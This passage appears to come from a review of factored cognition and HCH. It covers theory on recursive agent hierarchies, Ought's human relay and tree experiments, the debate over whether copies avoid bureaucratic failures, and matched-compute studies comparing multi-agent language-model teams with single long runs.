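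*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) analyses the case in which the context stays the same size however long the input is. A plain hierarchy of subtasks is then only as powerful as a pushdown automaton, a machine that keeps its notes in a pile and can read only the top one. The pile corresponds to the copies waiting for replies. The hierarchy can check whether every opening bracket in a long text has a closing one, by starting a subtask at each opening bracket and ending it at the matching closing one. But it can't check whether a string consists of some number of As, then the same number of Bs, then the same number of Cs. It can start a subtask for each A and end one for each B, but then no waiting subtasks are left to record how many Cs there should be.

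References to earlier work, similar to pointers, remove this limit by letting the system look up any of its past results, provided that it can create as many different references as it needs. Viriyasuthee also found that if a task consists of N results that depend on each other, the time a plain hierarchy needs can grow as 2^N, while a system with references needs about N² log N. The plain hierarchy takes longer because, as in the tape-cell tree, it has to recompute shared results.

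For people with fifteen minutes each, pointers matter more than the exponential-time theorem, because without pointers the theorem covers only problems short enough for every copy to read in full.

### Training a model to call itself

Yang and colleagues also tested recursion in practice, first on SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. In one puzzle, five scientists are deciding whether to join a project. The model assumes that Alice joins and makes a call to work out what follows. The conditions then require Carol both to join and to stay out, so the call returns "No". The model next assumes that Alice doesn't join, which also leads to a contradiction, so the puzzle has no solution.

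They trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters to follow this procedure on easy and medium puzzles. They then tested it on 100 new puzzles at each of three levels of difficulty, including hard ones with 31 to 50 conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to make recursive calls | 98 | 95 | 64 |
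| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

This comparison is weak evidence about recursion itself, because the small model had trained on worked solutions to puzzles of this kind, while the larger models, which date from 2024 and 2025, had only a prompt. With 100 hard puzzles, the margin of error on the 64% is about nine percentage points either way, so the small model did better than guessing but still failed often.

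The second experiment is a fairer test. The task is to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in Go on a four-by-four board. An exact solver produced a proof for each position, and Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a small network on the same proofs, presented in different ways. The first network received each proof as a single long transcript. The second worked in one context but replaced each finished part of the proof with its result. The third handled each part in a separate call.

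| Measure | Long transcript | One context with summaries | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire proof correct, searches like those in training | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Entire proof correct, longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Most text in view at once (tokens) | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three networks named the right winner in over 96% of ordinary positions, but the answer is only "win" or "lose", so a network can get it right with a faulty proof. When the researchers also required a consistent proof with legal moves, the network using one long transcript scored 81.6%, the one using summaries 90.6%, and the one using recursive calls 96.9%.

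The results suggest that a narrow view can help even when the total work is similar. This is likely because each call in a long search looks much like a call in a short one, whereas a long transcript is unlike anything in the network's training data. The work wasn't exactly equal, because recursive proofs of the longer searches contained about 40% more text than the plain transcripts. In both experiments, the training data also showed the model how to split the problem.

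### One error in a thousand

The theorem assumes that every node follows the right procedure without error. If each call has a one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong and the answer depends on 1,000 calls, the chance that all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Raising this to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Even at that rate, a task with a million necessary calls would almost certainly fail.

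In the Go experiment, the trained recursive network got 38.5% of the longer searches entirely right. These searches averaged 316 calls, so if errors are independent, about three calls in a thousand were faulty. The test was lenient because the network always continued from the correct text, even after it made a mistake.

Yang and colleagues reply that a single run would face the same risk if it had to write equally long text. They add that recursion limits some of the damage, because a call returns only its answer and not any confusion along the way. This helps if a copy goes wrong and then recovers, but a wrong final answer still reaches the copy that made the call.

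Storing answers makes errors less frequent but more damaging, because one wrong entry could mislead every node that looks it up. If copies get one answer in a thousand wrong, there is a 64% chance that all 441 answers in the 20-step example are right. Having three copies vote on each answer, as in the comet calculation, would raise that chance to 99.9% if their errors are independent.

### People as transistors

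Wentworth objected that a proof that HCH can run any program is worth little for alignment. Each person could act as a transistor, one of the tiny switches in a computer chip. Enough people, connected in the right way, could run any program, including a very capable AI system. That program could still do harm even if somebody checked that every transistor switched correctly.

The tape-cell tree is such an arrangement. A copy who works out what is in cell 7 after step 20 can't tell whether the machine is adding up a bill or planning a fraud. As with Yudkowsky's immortal dog, the copy's good intentions have no effect on the result. The copies also need a program before they can start. A program that solves the problem could be run on an ordinary computer instead, and when nobody has one, as with choosing an economic policy, the theorem doesn't help the copies find it.

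People in the tree might instead divide a proof into lemmas, or a house search into neighbourhoods, and understand what each part was for. The theorem allows a much wider class of decompositions, and nobody has proved that this narrower class reaches EXP or anything like it. The Go and SAT experiments don't settle this either. A person might well suppose that Alice joins and see what follows, but in these experiments a solver made such choices. In other work, researchers simply prompt a model to split up its own task.

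One reader found Hubinger's proofs about HCH less convincing than a similar proof about debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. In the debate proof, the systems narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can check, as one might hope they would in a real debate. In Hubinger's proofs, HCH simulates a Turing machine, which the reader didn't expect any real system to do.

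Defenders of factored cognition also point out that people already build huge systems, such as chip factories and the tens of millions of lines of code in the Linux kernel, from parts they understand. Wentworth's counterexample is a neural network. Wentworth understands transistors, processors, compilers and training code, and how they fit together, but not what goes on inside the trained network.

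## What happened when people solved problems in short, separate shifts?

The theorems about trees assume workers who follow a given procedure without error. In Ought's experiments from 2018 to 2020, the workers were people who made mistakes and had to figure out for themselves how to divide a problem. Some worked in a relay and others in a tree.

### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually call for a computer program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are about 190 million, so a solver needs a clever method as well as working code. The website checks answers automatically.

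Each programmer spent ten minutes on a problem, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor, and then handed both to somebody who had seen none of the earlier work. The organisers thought one programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem and expected the relay to be much slower. The programmers started 40 problems, worked 48 hours in total and solved four of the problems.

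That is an average of 72 minutes, or about seven shifts, per problem. One chain had 41 people, so the others averaged about an hour each, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. A typical relay therefore stopped after roughly the time a single programmer might have needed to solve the problem. A single programmer would presumably have solved far more than four of the 40 in that time, so the relay was probably less efficient, but we can't tell from these figures whether it was three times slower or fifty times slower.

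Some chains made good progress. On the problem Prize Strings, the players built quickly on each other's work and got the right answer after three attempts. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, the players came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer after thirteen attempts, but the problem still counts as unsolved.

The chain of 41 worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem about numbers that contain every digit. The program recorded which digits each number contained, but one faulty line marked the first digit as absent. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure. One person writing the whole program might have missed it too, but in the chain a new player had to learn the code every ten minutes.

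One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, and in the overhead model extra workers add nothing at that point. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific job to do. One problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Other jobs, such as finding a bug, were harder to separate because a player often had to understand both the problem and the code.

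Ought (2018) noted several habits that seemed to help: spending part of a shift simplifying the notes for the next person, writing tests for finished pieces of code, and keeping a task list that showed which steps were ready to start and which were still too vague. But volunteers usually needed several attempts to learn to leave the problem in better shape instead of racing to solve it, and most worked on only a few problems, so they had little practice.

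The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems like these. They didn't rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and they spread the work thinly over 40 problems. Skill also varied so much that some players couldn't have solved their problem even with unlimited time, so it's hard to attribute failures to the short shifts. Copies of one strong programmer would at least all have the necessary skill.

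Before anyone played, Rohin Shah predicted that one hard puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 250 hours of work. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, but thought the fifth player might just read the question, ignore the notes and work out the answer. A participant told Wentworth that something like this did happen, and that the same person usually solved the problem. Such a success is due to one programmer's speed rather than the relay, though the players who solved Prize Strings do seem to have built on each other's work.

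### Reading comprehension in a tree

In the same autumn, Ought tested trees with an app called Mosaic. Groups of seven to ten people, from OpenAI and similar organisations, met online for seven one-hour sessions. In nearly all the sessions, they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds for each node.

According to Ought, questions that take one person five to ten minutes took groups working in short shifts at least one to two hours, or about twelve times as long. The groups finished only a few of them. Total labour may have increased by even more, since several people were working at once. Ought thought the 90-second limit had made people frantic and that limiting how much each node could read and write would work better. It was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more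 practice and time.

In 2019 Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in a tree to asking them to judge answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing answers to even moderately interesting questions took extremely large trees, and that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, proposed different answers. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each question, and another judge, under the same limits, chose between them.

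More than 60 people were soon spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments, so each week took about three times the labour of the entire relay. But the trees grew too large. One ran for more than two months without producing an answer, even though 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions. Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only this game or this kind of review. Ought decided that a few people should work on strategies intensively, and acknowledged that it hadn't yet shown the method worked reliably.

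### Judging arguments about films

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a later experiment with shorter arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert looked for quotations that undermined the argument.

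Each judge saw a single step, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged every step. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the main claim counted as false. For comparison, other judges saw the main claim with a few quotations and no subclaims, or the main claim alone.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
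|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The quotations gave judges some ability to tell true claims from false ones. Without them, judges were guessing, and they got only 20 of 51 claims right when they had to choose between true and false. Adding subclaims took about four and a half times as much labour (1,552 judgements instead of 344), but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

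Ought also chose the cut-offs behind these figures after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims fell as low as 55%, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

Many errors arose because a short quotation left out something important. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by the quotations "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The whole review made it clear that the activists were older, and that one had finished college, but the clues were too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A paragraph about the miseries of a film's heroine showed that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence in it revealed much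 about the film's quality.

These cases resemble Christiano's random function, where one has to hear the whole string, but are much less extreme. The judge would have understood at once if the second expert had written "one of them is a college graduate", but the rules allowed only quotations. Ought suggested changing this. So some of the failures came from the rules and might disappear under better ones.

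An ordinary reader would need about four minutes to read a 5,000-character review. Ought collected about 32 judgements for each argument with subclaims and still got nearly a third of the claims wrong. The experiment tested whether people who can't read the whole text can check experts who have, so it isn't a fair comparison between a tree and one long deliberator. It does suggest how much a limited view can reduce accuracy on a task that would be easy with the full text. The sample of claims was also unusual, because Ought's staff wrote them and were told to choose ones that suited arguments with subclaims.

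Nobody seems to have run a larger test of a tree of people since. Ought's later posts are about forecasting and Elicit, an AI research assistant. When someone asked in 2022 whether anyone was still studying factored cognition, Ought's staff named several interested researchers but no new experiment with people.

### Chains of players and small programming tasks

Better-controlled experiments have tested related arrangements. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, came closest to comparing a relay with a long deliberator. They put 80 people into ten chains of eight to play ten simple video games with unfamiliar rules. Each player had two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player, starting from the text they had received. Later players won more levels, improving by an average of about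 one and a half levels per generation over the ten games.

A separate group had played the games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average solo player in roughly the same number of lives. Tessler and colleagues caution that the solo players may have taken more risks because their lives were unlimited. Counting lives also leaves out the time that players in a chain spent reading and writing, which was the main overhead in the programming relay.

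The chains probably did well because a few sentences could convey most of what a player had learned. The median message grew from two sentences to six, whereas some programmers had to read ten pages. Players could also test the advice within seconds by playing. If one player did badly, the message usually still reached the next player, who could often make up the loss.

*Language and Experience* (2025) tested AI agents instead of people. Their scores rose over ten generations in every game they hadn't mastered in the first generation. Scores sometimes dropped when a message described only one of two good strategies and steered later agents away from the other.

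*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which each learner makes a fixed number of observations and passes on its beliefs through a channel with limited capacity. In the model, a fraction of a bit of extra capacity can determine whether knowledge keeps growing or plateaus.

Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, tested short tasks prepared in advance. Their 28 developers worked four hours each, more than twice the relay's total labour, on parts of a small online-shopping service. Half worked alone in the usual way, and the other half worked in teams of seven on small self-contained tasks, such as adding one behaviour to a function, that didn't require knowing the rest of the program.

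A team of seven got 5.76 times as much done per hour as one developer working alone. Individual productivity fell by a factor of 1.3, and reviewers found no significant difference in the quality of the code. Developers with small tasks made their first contribution after 44 minutes, compared with 164 minutes for those working alone. Aghayi and LaToza didn't count the effort of preparing the tasks, and they had only two teams of seven. Still, short tasks apparently do little harm to productivity or quality once somebody has divided the work well. In the relay, players had to work out the divisions themselves during their ten-minute turns.

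### Would copies avoid the problems of organisations?

Wentworth wasn't surprised that the relay did badly. In 2022 Wentworth argued that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people knows how poorly people split up problems. Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and thinks real bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them want to help. On this view, organisations lack good interfaces, meaning ways to divide a problem so that people working on one part need to know little about the rest.

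The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that the members of real organisations, unlike copies, have different interests and values, even when most are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so an organisation can't add coordinators whenever it needs them. Dai noted that economic theories of why firms exist depend on the assumption that people want different things, and that most of the inefficiencies in those theories would vanish without it.

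Wentworth answered that groups also have to assign credit, which means working out whose contribution led to a good or bad result. Selfish people make this harder by exaggerating their own part, but it can be difficult even if everyone is honest. Wentworth had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another participant in the discussion described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating what they were allowed to do. They replaced most of the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection they took. They already trusted each other to report their risks honestly. The charge saved time because each person could see how much an outing would cost the others. Dai agreed that prices can be useful but said that people with different interests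 also have a reason to misstate them. Dai also doubted that laborious calculations would be a serious problem for a tree with unlimited free labour.

Shared values might not stop misleading but persuasive messages from spreading up the tree either. Wentworth thinks people tend to reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, or to blame a failed prediction on someone else's part of the work. Copies would inherit these habits, and an answer sounds more convincing without the counterevidence. None of the experiments tested this, though the music-review trees did contain misleading answers that Ought had told one expert to supply.

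The relay gives some support to Wentworth's view on passing information. The volunteers had no obvious reason to mislead each other, yet they still lost much of what earlier players had learned. But they also differed in skill, had no agreed method, and had only about seven shifts per problem, far short of Dai's unlimited labour. With unlimited labour, other chains could have rewritten the 41-person program from scratch and compared the results, which would probably have exposed the bug. Taking twelve times as long to answer a question in a tree makes the answer more expensive, but it doesn't show that the tree can't answer it.

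Shah emphasised that copies need to work out a coordination protocol only once. Suppose it takes ten hours to learn a good system for notes and hand-overs. Teaching it to 103 programmers would take 1,030 hours of their time, more than 20 times as long as they spent on the relay. If one programmer spent ten hours learning it before being copied, every copy would know it. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if the case for HCH depends on it, testing such protocols on people should be a high priority.

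The relay's players were too inexperienced to provide that test. Ought's 2019 experiments are more relevant because many people worked on them for months and still didn't find good strategies. Copying makes a protocol easy to share only after somebody has found it.

Shah imagined that a team of his own copies would do much better than one, provided they had time to practise a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth agreed that a small team of his copies would do far better than one, but expected that few copies would be enough. He imagined that they would politely refuse to take part in an actual HCH tree. He also distrusted this kind of intuition, reasoning that most people probably think an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failures. Most of them are probably wrong, he thought, because the organisations that fail are made up of fairly typical people.

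Their agreement about small teams doesn't extend to a tree of short-lived copies, because a few Wentworths who can talk all day and remember yesterday's work are much more like an ordinary startup. Another commenter argued to Wentworth that companies prove the value of dividing work. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can always match one person by letting one of them do the whole job, so the question is whether they can succeed when each does only a small part. The success of companies doesn't settle this either, because their employees may spend years learning the business.

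Small trials may also be weak evidence about very large trees. One participant in a related discussion pointed out that amplification could work even if nobody ever showed that people who hadn't read a textbook could solve its hardest exercise in short shifts. The person replying agreed, and thought Ought had deliberately chosen tasks where success would support a case for safety, even though failure wouldn't rule amplification out. Wentworth objected that real bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing it works at an untried size. If larger trees do work better, some improvement should be visible at sizes people can test. For example, a group with a well-practised protocol should solve problems in 200 shifts that it can't solve in 20.

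## With the same total computation, do many copies of a language model beat one long run?

Ought's volunteers differed in skill, and nobody gave one person working alone the same total time as a relay or a tree. Experiments with language models can avoid both problems. All copies of a model have the same knowledge, an experimenter can easily run a hundred of them, and the computer measures how much each one writes. Researchers can therefore give a team of copies and a single run the same total computation and compare how many answers each gets right.

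Copies of a model can still disagree, because a model normally picks each token partly at random.

### Counting the thinking

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Thinking tokens are the tokens in this reasoning, not counting the question or the final answer, and they are the closest thing a model has to minutes of thought. In a matched-budget comparison, the copies together can use up to the same total number of thinking tokens as the single long run.

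Without a matched budget, nobody can tell whether a team did well because its members worked together or because they wrote more. Five copies that debate for three rounds make fifteen calls to the model, while a single run makes one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a reanalysis of nine studies of model teams, gives an example from an experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single run got 67.0% of the answers right on average, and five copies that debated got 71.5%. A simple vote on the answers those five copies gave before they debated would have scored 74.7%, so the debate did not cause the 4.5-point gain over a single run. It used more computation than the vote and lowered the score by 3.2 points, although half of that loss came from one model on one arithmetic test.

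### One run against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put single runs and teams under the same limit on thinking tokens. They used two sets of questions, FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue, which require several facts in succession, such as finding who directed a film, where that person was born, and which river runs through the town. They tested models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Gemini 2.5), with limits from 100 to 10,000 tokens, and organised the copies in five ways:

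- Sequential: a planner divides the question into steps, and workers take them in order and pass their results on, as in a relay.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner divides the question into separate parts, and workers solve them side by side, as in a tree with one layer of helpers.
- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic each receive the whole question.
- Debate: two copies answer and then criticise each other.
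- Ensemble: several copies answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In all but the ensemble, a further copy writes the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions:

| Arrangement | Limit of 100 tokens | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
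| Subtask-parallel | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

The single run has the highest average at every limit except 100 tokens. With 10,000 tokens, it is less than a point ahead of the three arrangements in which copies work on the whole question, but 2.7 and 3.9 points ahead of the two that divide it. Those two most resemble a tree and a relay.

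The teams' lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence in their favour. Tran and Kiela note that neither teams nor single runs can produce useful reasoning with so few tokens, and some teams exceeded the limit. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported thinking tokens were 320 for the sequential team and 84 for the single run.

At the higher limits, the single run usually stopped well short of the limit. With Qwen3 on MuSiQue and a limit of 10,000 tokens, it used 1,462 on average and got 27.1% right, while the ensemble used 6,230 and got 24.5%. Using fewer tokens makes the single run's result more impressive, but the experiment doesn't show how a single run would do if it used all 10,000.

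Debate clearly beat an ordinary single run with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, scoring 47.0% to 41.9% at a limit of 5,000 tokens. But it also used about three times as many thinking tokens by Gemini's own count, which Tran and Kiela consider unreliable. When they instructed the model to list and weigh possible interpretations of the question before answering, the single run's score rose to 45.5%. Most of debate's advantage may therefore have come from getting the model to think more.

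With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, Tran and Kiela also found 124 questions that only the single run got right and 72 that only the sequential team got right. When only the team was right, it had usually considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single run. When only the single run was right, the team had often drifted away from the question, and in 23 cases the team's reasoning contained the right answer but its final answer did not.

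### Why passing messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela explain the single run's advantage with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single run has in view, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. With I standing for the amount of information one thing gives about another:

`I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)`

Messages M based on a text C can't contain more information about the answer than C does, so an ideal reader of C would do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

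The theorem is correct, but it is about information, not thinking. The question "What is 351 × 5019?" already contains all the information needed to answer it, but someone still has to do the multiplication. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi similarly argues that in debate, a model with limited abilities can benefit from extra computation even if it learns nothing new. So the inequality explains how passing messages can hurt a team, but it doesn't rule out that dividing the work helps more.

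It also assumes that the single run makes good use of all the text it is given. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it can't by damaging Qwen3's input text. The sequential team gained an advantage only when the damage was heavy, and the advantage was small. With 30% of the tokens blanked out, the single run still outscored the team, 23.4% to 22.1%. At 50% they were level, and at 70% the team led by 23.1% to 22.0%, a difference that could be chance. Replacing tokens with random words produced a clearer reversal, but adding irrelevant sentences never put the team ahead.

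### Does talking add anything to voting?

PACE reports that teams did 0.7 points worse on average over 96 comparisons with matched thinking tokens. All 96 come from Tran and Kiela's results for the debate and sequential teams, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence. The average also includes the 100-token limit, and at the higher limits the teams were between 1.2 and 3.5 points behind.

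PACE includes another 18 comparisons, independent of these, from a study by Kim and colleagues that gave teams and single agents the same number of iterations on programming and computer tasks. The teams scored 4.2 points lower on average, but each comparison used only 20 tasks, so one task changes a score by five points.

In the wider reanalysis, a team beat a single answer from the same model in 123 comparisons. Extra attempts explain the team's success in 53 of them, where the advantage disappeared when the model could answer several times and vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cautions that the nine studies are not a representative sample, and that six of them are sceptical audits of model teams.

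He also ran his own experiment with 250 multiple-choice questions and copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In the debate, five copies answered, then read each other's answers and revised their own, for three rounds in all. In mixture-of-agents, several copies answer independently and other copies merge their answers into one.

| Method | Tokens per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,172 | 40.8% |
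| Vote among 16 answers | 13,982 | 58.1% |
| Debate | 19,571 | 56.7% |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 19,144 | 55.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 13,409 | 50.8% |

These figures count all tokens, including those the copies read, because reading each other's messages accounts for a large part of the computation in a debate. A debate among five copies over three rounds makes only fifteen calls to the model, but here it used as many tokens as 22 independent answers.

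In the fourth row's version, each copy received messages about unrelated questions, and the team still did nearly as well. Almost all of the debate's advantage over a single answer therefore seems to come from answering repeatedly and voting, rather than from what the copies told each other. Part of that advantage arises because 16% of the single answers were cut off or unreadable and counted as wrong, which a vote can make up for.

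Discussion also made the copies agree too readily. After debating, all five gave the same wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered independently. This supports the worry that copies of one person would find the same bad arguments persuasive.

Correctness was correlated at 0.49 between copies, so by the formula for correlated guesses, sixteen answers were worth about two independent ones. Combining Llama with a different model, Qwen 2.5, reduced the correlation considerably, but a vote across the two models was only 0.3 points more accurate. This was only one pair of small models, so the result doesn't settle whether a more varied team would do better.

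*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result for teams. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from the same benchmark. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time, a vote among ten answers 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. PACE quotes the gains over voting, 1.3 points for debate and 2.7 for mixture-of-agents, as achieved with comparable computation.

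These gains are small. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on each score is almost three points either way, and Wunderlich and colleagues picked the best results from dozens of configurations. They also measured computation by estimated running time, not tokens. Still, accuracy kept rising as they added copies and layers of merging, while voting levelled off at about ten answers. A larger model may be better at combining several answers than the small one in PACE, where mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting with the same computation.

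Extra computation helped most on hard questions. Wunderlich and colleagues found that 15 to 20 times as much computation raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones.

Neither experiment compared the team with a strong long run. When Wunderlich and colleagues had a single run repeatedly criticise and revise its answer, it did worse than a run that answered once. In PACE, the run meant to think longer wrote slightly less than the ordinary one.

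### One long chain or many short ones?

Other studies have compared longer reasoning directly with more attempts. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (*Let Me Think!*, 2025) built a task in which short attempts are nearly useless. The model receives a jumbled list of links that form two separate paths, and must identify which of two end points lies on the same path as a given starting point.

Suppose each path has 100 links, and a run can look up which points are next to a given point. A run with 99 look-ups always finds the answer by following the path. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that a run with 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. Taking a vote among such runs doesn't help, however many there are.

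They also trained small models on a harder version, in which the path has junctions, detours and dead ends. On the hardest maps, a model that had learned to search and turn back always found a valid route, while a model that had learned only from examples of the shortest route never did. Guessing at each junction gives a 1 in 768 chance of taking the shortest route on such a map, so a 99% chance of at least one success would take about 3,500 independent attempts. Each further junction multiplies the number of attempts by about four.

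This resembles the comet calculation, where a second copy can't start until the first has finished. But the short runs in this experiment couldn't pass anything on. If a run with 49 look-ups could pass the point it had reached to the next run, three runs in sequence would solve the problem that a million isolated runs can't. The result shows that copies need to build on each other's work, but not that each must do a large share of it.

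*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) made a similar comparison using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In one arrangement, a model made three, six or nine independent attempts at a question, and a vote among the answers decided the result. In the other, it made the same number of attempts in sequence, each starting from the reasoning of the previous ones. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, so the total limit was the same. The sequential attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons.

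The largest difference was on a set of 30 mathematics problems. With six attempts, Qwen3-235B solved 23 problems when it could build on earlier attempts and 9 when it couldn't. The token limit on each attempt may explain much of this gap, because a solution that needs 10,000 tokens doesn't fit into any independent attempt, but a series of attempts can finish it. On the science questions, which probably need less writing, the difference was often only one or two points. The results may therefore show how much a short limit on each copy hurts performance when copies can't continue each other's work, rather than the general advantage of sequential reasoning that Sharma and Chopra describe.

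Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the opposite when they set no such limit on how long models could think. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), they compared independent attempts at mathematics and programming problems with a series of attempts in which the model was given one or more of its earlier solutions. For the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better.

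Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. The best one was that a model explores less when it sees its earlier solution. In one series, the seventh and eighth solutions used nearly the same faulty argument and gave the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735. Voting wasn't the main reason for the gap, because it remained when they also combined the answers in a series by voting. The amount of text in view wasn't the reason either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't lower accuracy.

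The later attempts also contained much less thinking. When the model could see all its previous solutions, its reasoning sometimes averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. The two arrangements therefore produced the same number of solutions with different amounts of computation. Independent attempts may have done better partly because the model thought more, and presumably also because each attempt had a fresh view, as copies of a person would.

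*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compares two ways to use 16,000 tokens on mathematics problems. One tells a model to keep thinking whenever it tries to finish, and the other starts several independent lines of reasoning. The independent lines were about 22% more accurate, because a model forced to continue can change a right answer to a wrong one.

Even without such pressure, the answers with the longest reasoning are often the least accurate. According to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), when a model answers the same mathematics question several times, the answer with the shortest reasoning is 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more likely to be right than one picked at random. This is only a correlation. A run that has made a mistake may write more because it is stuck, in which case stopping it earlier wouldn't correct its answer.

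The studies are easier to reconcile if each problem has a minimum length of reasoning. Below that length, a run can't reach the answer, and isolated copies mostly repeat the same failure. Well above it, a run starts to repeat its earlier reasoning, and the tokens would be more useful in a new attempt. Mirtaheri and colleagues likewise expect the best mix of longer runs and extra attempts to depend on the problem, with extra attempts becoming more useful once each one is long enough.

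### Equal computation and equal time

All these comparisons held some measure of total work equal. Someone who needs an answer by tonight cares more about how long it takes. As in the house search, copies working side by side can finish the same amount of work much sooner. If ten copies instead get as much time as the single run, each can write as many tokens as the single run does.

The team then contains ten long runs, so one can do everything the single run does while the other nine make further attempts. If the team can reliably pick the best answer, it can't do worse than the single run, but it uses ten times the computation. PACE treats elapsed time as a separate resource because two arrangements can use the same number of tokens and finish at very different times.

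Equal token counts don't mean exactly equal computation either. To write each new token, most language models compare it with all the earlier ones in view. One run of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million of these comparisons, while ten runs of 1,000 tokens need only about 5 million in total. The comparisons are only part of a model's work, so matching the runs by token count gives the long run a slight advantage in computation.

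OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a striking example of parallel labour. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found a solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. Together the agents worked for about 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about a century without a break.

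A single agent would have needed a century to do the same amount of work, so parallel labour mattered for getting the proof in four days. But there is no single run with the same total computation to compare it with. We don't know whether one agent would have found the proof after a hundred years, after one year or not at all. We also don't know how long the longest chain of dependent steps was. Mathematics also suits repeated attempts unusually well, because a proof checker can verify whether an attempt succeeded.

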